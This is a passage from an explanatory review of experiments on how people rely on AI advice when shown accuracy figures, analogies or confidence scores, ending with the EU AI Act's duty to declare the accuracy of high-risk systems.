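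The groups may also have differed before they saw any advice. Participants made their first decision on each application before the analogy appeared, so if the analogy group's first decisions were worse, some of its loss may not have come from how it used the advice. Those worse first decisions might be due to chance, although chance would be unlikely to produce a difference as large as the final one. The analogy itself might also have affected them, because everyone in the group had read it by their second application. Other researchers could use the public dataset to check whether the groups' first decisions differed.

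### Does 75% feel like less than 75%?

People may also understand a percentage and still give it too little weight. In prospect theory, a psychological theory of decisions under risk, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low probabilities were higher. Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) propose that people treat stated accuracy the same way.

A common formula for this distortion is

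*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

where *w*(*p*) is the weight a person gives to a probability *p*, and a γ below 1 produces the distortion. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who developed the theory, estimated γ at 0.61 from people's choices between gambles with possible gains. With that value, 75% has a weight of only about 0.57. If loan participants gave the system's accuracy so little weight, a fairly modest opinion of their own skill would have been enough to make them reject its advice. That would fit the lack of any difference between the people who saw the figure and those who did not.

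But the formula leaves the order of probabilities unchanged. If people distort their own accuracy in the same way as the system's, the more accurate of the two still seems more accurate. Underweighting could cause under-reliance only if people discount a percentage they read on a screen more than they discount their own confidence. Even then, they would have to rate themselves above 57%, when people in the pilot were right 43% of the time, so they would still have to overestimate themselves, though by less than without underweighting.

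The formula also doesn't easily explain why people respond so little to differences in stated accuracy. With the same γ, 60% has a weight of 0.47 and 95% a weight of 0.79, so the gap narrows only from 0.35 to 0.32. Yet in the speed-dating experiment, the highest stated accuracies raised average agreement by only about five percentage points.

Underweighting could explain the analogy group's lower accuracy only if the analogies led participants to give the system's stated accuracy even less weight. This may have happened with the participant who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong. But if it had happened across the group, its members should have switched to the advice less often, and He and colleagues found no significant decrease in switching.

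## What do the findings mean for telling people how accurate an AI system is?

Analogies did not improve decisions about loans, but He and colleagues still think analogies could help people who struggle to understand a figure. Since not everyone needs this help, they suggest offering an analogy when a user finds an explanation hard to follow. They advise designers to consider how familiar users are with the subject the analogy draws on, what users feel and expect about it, and how the comparison affects users' sense of risk.

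Comparing an AI system to something familiar can still mislead people about its accuracy. Most participants knew weather forecasts well, but He and colleagues note that many people think five-day forecasts are less reliable than they are, so the comparison can make a system seem less accurate than it is. A designer could catch this problem by first asking some users how often they think forecasts are right.

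Following this advice might make analogies clearer, but there is no evidence that it would improve decisions. In the loan experiments, people found familiar comparisons more useful but did not rely on the system more appropriately. The message was the same for every application, and the researchers suspect that some people stopped noticing it. They propose trying analogies for information that changes from case to case, such as the system's confidence in a single prediction. Laypeople may find this harder to interpret than an overall accuracy.

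### Analogies for a skin-cancer system

A later experiment used analogies that did change from case to case, but used them to explain the reasons for a prediction rather than its reliability. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) asked 280 people, most of them without medical knowledge, to judge whether 14 images of skin lesions showed cancer. Participants decided alone, then again with advice from an AI system that was right about ten of the 14. In a pilot, people without advice were right 59% of the time.

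The system based its predictions on medical concepts, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil on the lesion. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw which concepts counted as strong or moderate evidence. The other three groups read a sentence about what each concept implied, for example that a certain kind of streak is definitely a sign of cancer. One of these three also saw an analogy every time, such as that a beak is a definite sign of a bird, and another could see the analogy on request.

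| Shown with the advice | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Concepts and strength of evidence | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Sentence about each concept | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Sentence and analogy | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Sentence, with analogy on request | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The plain sentence made people significantly more willing to accept correct advice, but adding an analogy to every sentence removed nearly all of that gain. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.703), and the analogies did not help people learn which concepts pointed to cancer. All four groups with explanations reported more mental effort and took longer to decide than the group with advice alone.

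Only 24.5% of the people who always saw the analogies found them helpful, compared with 51.6% of those who could ask for them. This supports offering analogies on request, but only to reduce annoyance, because the on-request group did not rely on the advice significantly better. People's ratings of helpfulness were related to their trust in the system but not to their reliance on it.

Participants who found the analogies unhelpful most often complained that the analogies had no clear connection to the medical concepts. One wrote, "It was essentially saying water is wet". Another warned that an analogy for a simple concept could seem condescending. The way the analogies were chosen may partly explain these complaints. Crowd workers had written them for other tasks, and the researchers picked at random from those that expressed the right kind of relationship, so an analogy about a beak or a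 fish could appear with any lesion.

In the 2025 dissertation, He suggests that large language models could write better analogies on request and tailor them to each user. For instance, a model might prompt users for their opinion of weather forecasts before comparing an AI system's accuracy to that of forecasts. He describes this area as underexplored and has not tested the idea.

In another experiment in the dissertation, 306 people judged loan applications with explanations they could explore either on a dashboard or through a chatbot. People with the chatbot tended to rely on the system more, often too much. A version that used a language model made over-reliance worse and left people with a poorer understanding of how the system reached its decisions. A fluent, personal analogy could also lead to over-reliance if it made the system seem more trustworthy than it was.

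### What one overall figure leaves out

People who are told that a system is 75% accurate still don't know which quarter of its advice is wrong. In the skin-cancer experiment, the system's advice raised people's average accuracy from 56% to 80% on the ten images it classified correctly, but lowered their accuracy from 40% to 22% on the four it misclassified.

An accuracy figure can also hide what kind of mistakes a system makes. If 75% of applicants would repay their loans, a system that approves everyone is 75% accurate but never rejects an applicant who wouldn't repay.

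A confidence score, which estimates how likely each prediction is to be right, can give users more information than an overall accuracy figure. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on half of its cases and 55% on the other half, or 75% overall. A person who is right 65% of the time on both halves and knows only the overall figure does best by always following the system. If the system also shows its confidence in each prediction, the person can follow it on the first half and use their own judgement on the second. They will then be right in 80% of cases (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65), which is better than either could do alone.

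The benefit depends on the person being better than the system at something. Someone who is right 43% of the time, like the people in the loan pilot, should still follow advice that is right 55% of the time. Confidence scores would help them only if they could also tell which applications they were unusually good at judging.

Giving people more detail does not necessarily help them spot errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI system that was right in 75% of cases, so people who accepted all its advice would have relied on it appropriately 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the system's overall advice relied on it appropriately 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw separate advice for each type of data, along with explanations, did so 66.9% of the time. The extra detail made people follow the system more often, but they were no better at telling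 right advice from wrong.

### How people respond to confidence in each case

People tend to accept an AI system's stated confidence without question. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers made ten of the system's answers right and ten wrong. In eight puzzles the label suited the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In seven the label was misleading, and in the other five the confidence was medium.

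Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted and by 2 when it was misleading. Participants had little reason to believe the labels, since seven of the fifteen high or low labels were misleading.

Fregosi and colleagues describe labels that fitted every answer as well calibrated, but good calibration normally means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right over many cases. A well-calibrated system that is 90% confident will still be wrong one time in ten. Labels that fit every answer effectively reveal the solution, so the gain of 20 points probably overstates what people could get from confidence scores that are calibrated in the usual sense. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may have come from the puzzles.

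With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a system that is too confident or not confident enough. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots. An AI system named one colour as the most common and gave its confidence, and participants judged whether it was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the confidence score and the feedback after every judgement. The system was right half the time, and each person saw one of four kinds of confidence score.

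| Confidence score | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Reversed scores were hardest because higher confidence meant the system was more likely to be wrong. By the end, 44% of the people who saw them were still judging little better than chance, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

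Li and Steyvers modelled how people convert the system's confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)].

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the system and *w* is their sensitivity to its confidence. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69. Someone with those values would take a confidence of 75% to mean about 80%, and a confidence of 25% to mean about 46%. They would give 75% slightly too much weight, whereas Kamada and colleagues proposed that people give a stated accuracy too little. Among people with an overconfident system, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to nearly 3. Someone with those values would take a confidence of 60% to mean about a one-in-three chance of being right.

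This learning would be harder in most workplaces. In the study, the scores were so informative that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the system's, and they got feedback immediately. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have.

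Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared confidence scores with other kinds of help. They gave 100 students visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, and gave 80 students logic questions from a law school admission test. Each student answered ten questions. Twenty students solved the visual puzzles alone, and everyone else saw predictions from an AI system that was right on six of the ten questions. Some also saw an explanation by a language model, and others saw the probability that the system gave to each possible answer. The researchers measured how often people accepted right predictions, and how often they chose the correct answer when the prediction was wrong.

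| Task and help | Accepted right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law test, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law test, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law test, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from more than twice as many wrong predictions as people who read explanations. But the differences in recovery between the groups were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), and neither probabilities nor explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing the prediction alone did. The explanations and probabilities also came from different models, and one model's errors may have been easier to spot.

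Cohen and colleagues calculated that a simple rule would have made better use of the same probabilities, raising accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule uses the system's top answer whenever its probability is more than ten percentage points above the runner-up's, and the participant's answer otherwise. It would have corrected slightly fewer wrong predictions than the participants did, but it would have accepted 95% of the right ones, whereas the participants again rejected too much good advice.

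On the law questions, explanations worked best, and showing probabilities worked no better than showing the prediction alone. The researchers got these probabilities by prompting a language model to state its confidence in each answer. The model often gave very high figures for wrong answers, so even a careful reader can't use such scores to find the system's mistakes.

### The duty to declare accuracy in the EU

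The EU's AI Act will soon require the instructions for each high-risk AI system to state the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics (Article 15(3)). A recital of the Act also urges providers to communicate this information to deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

The duty does not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

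A stated accuracy could help a bank decide whether to buy a system. The bank can compare the figure with those of rival systems and with the record of its own loan officers. If the system is clearly better than the officers, the bank can tell them to follow the system's advice unless they have a specific reason not to. The officers then don't need to judge their own ability correctly.

However, the declared figure may not describe the cases that the bank's officers will see. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues told 27 people that an AI system had been about 76% accurate on visual puzzles. This was a rough average for two models, one 87.9% accurate on a large test set and the other 62.5% accurate on sixteen puzzles. The published results imply that when participants initially disagreed with a prediction, the prediction was right only 52% of the time. Some drop is normal, because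 people and systems tend to agree on the easy cases, but someone who relied on the 76% to settle a disagreement would have been badly misled. A bank would therefore need to test a system on its own past applicants and check separately how often the system approves bad loans and how often it refuses good ones.

The declaration will probably be less useful to the loan officers themselves. In the Delft experiment, people saw the stated accuracy beside every piece of advice, where it was much harder to miss than in a manual, but it had no detectable effect on their reliance. Confidence scores could better show officers which advice to question, if the bank has checked the scores against the outcomes of past loans.
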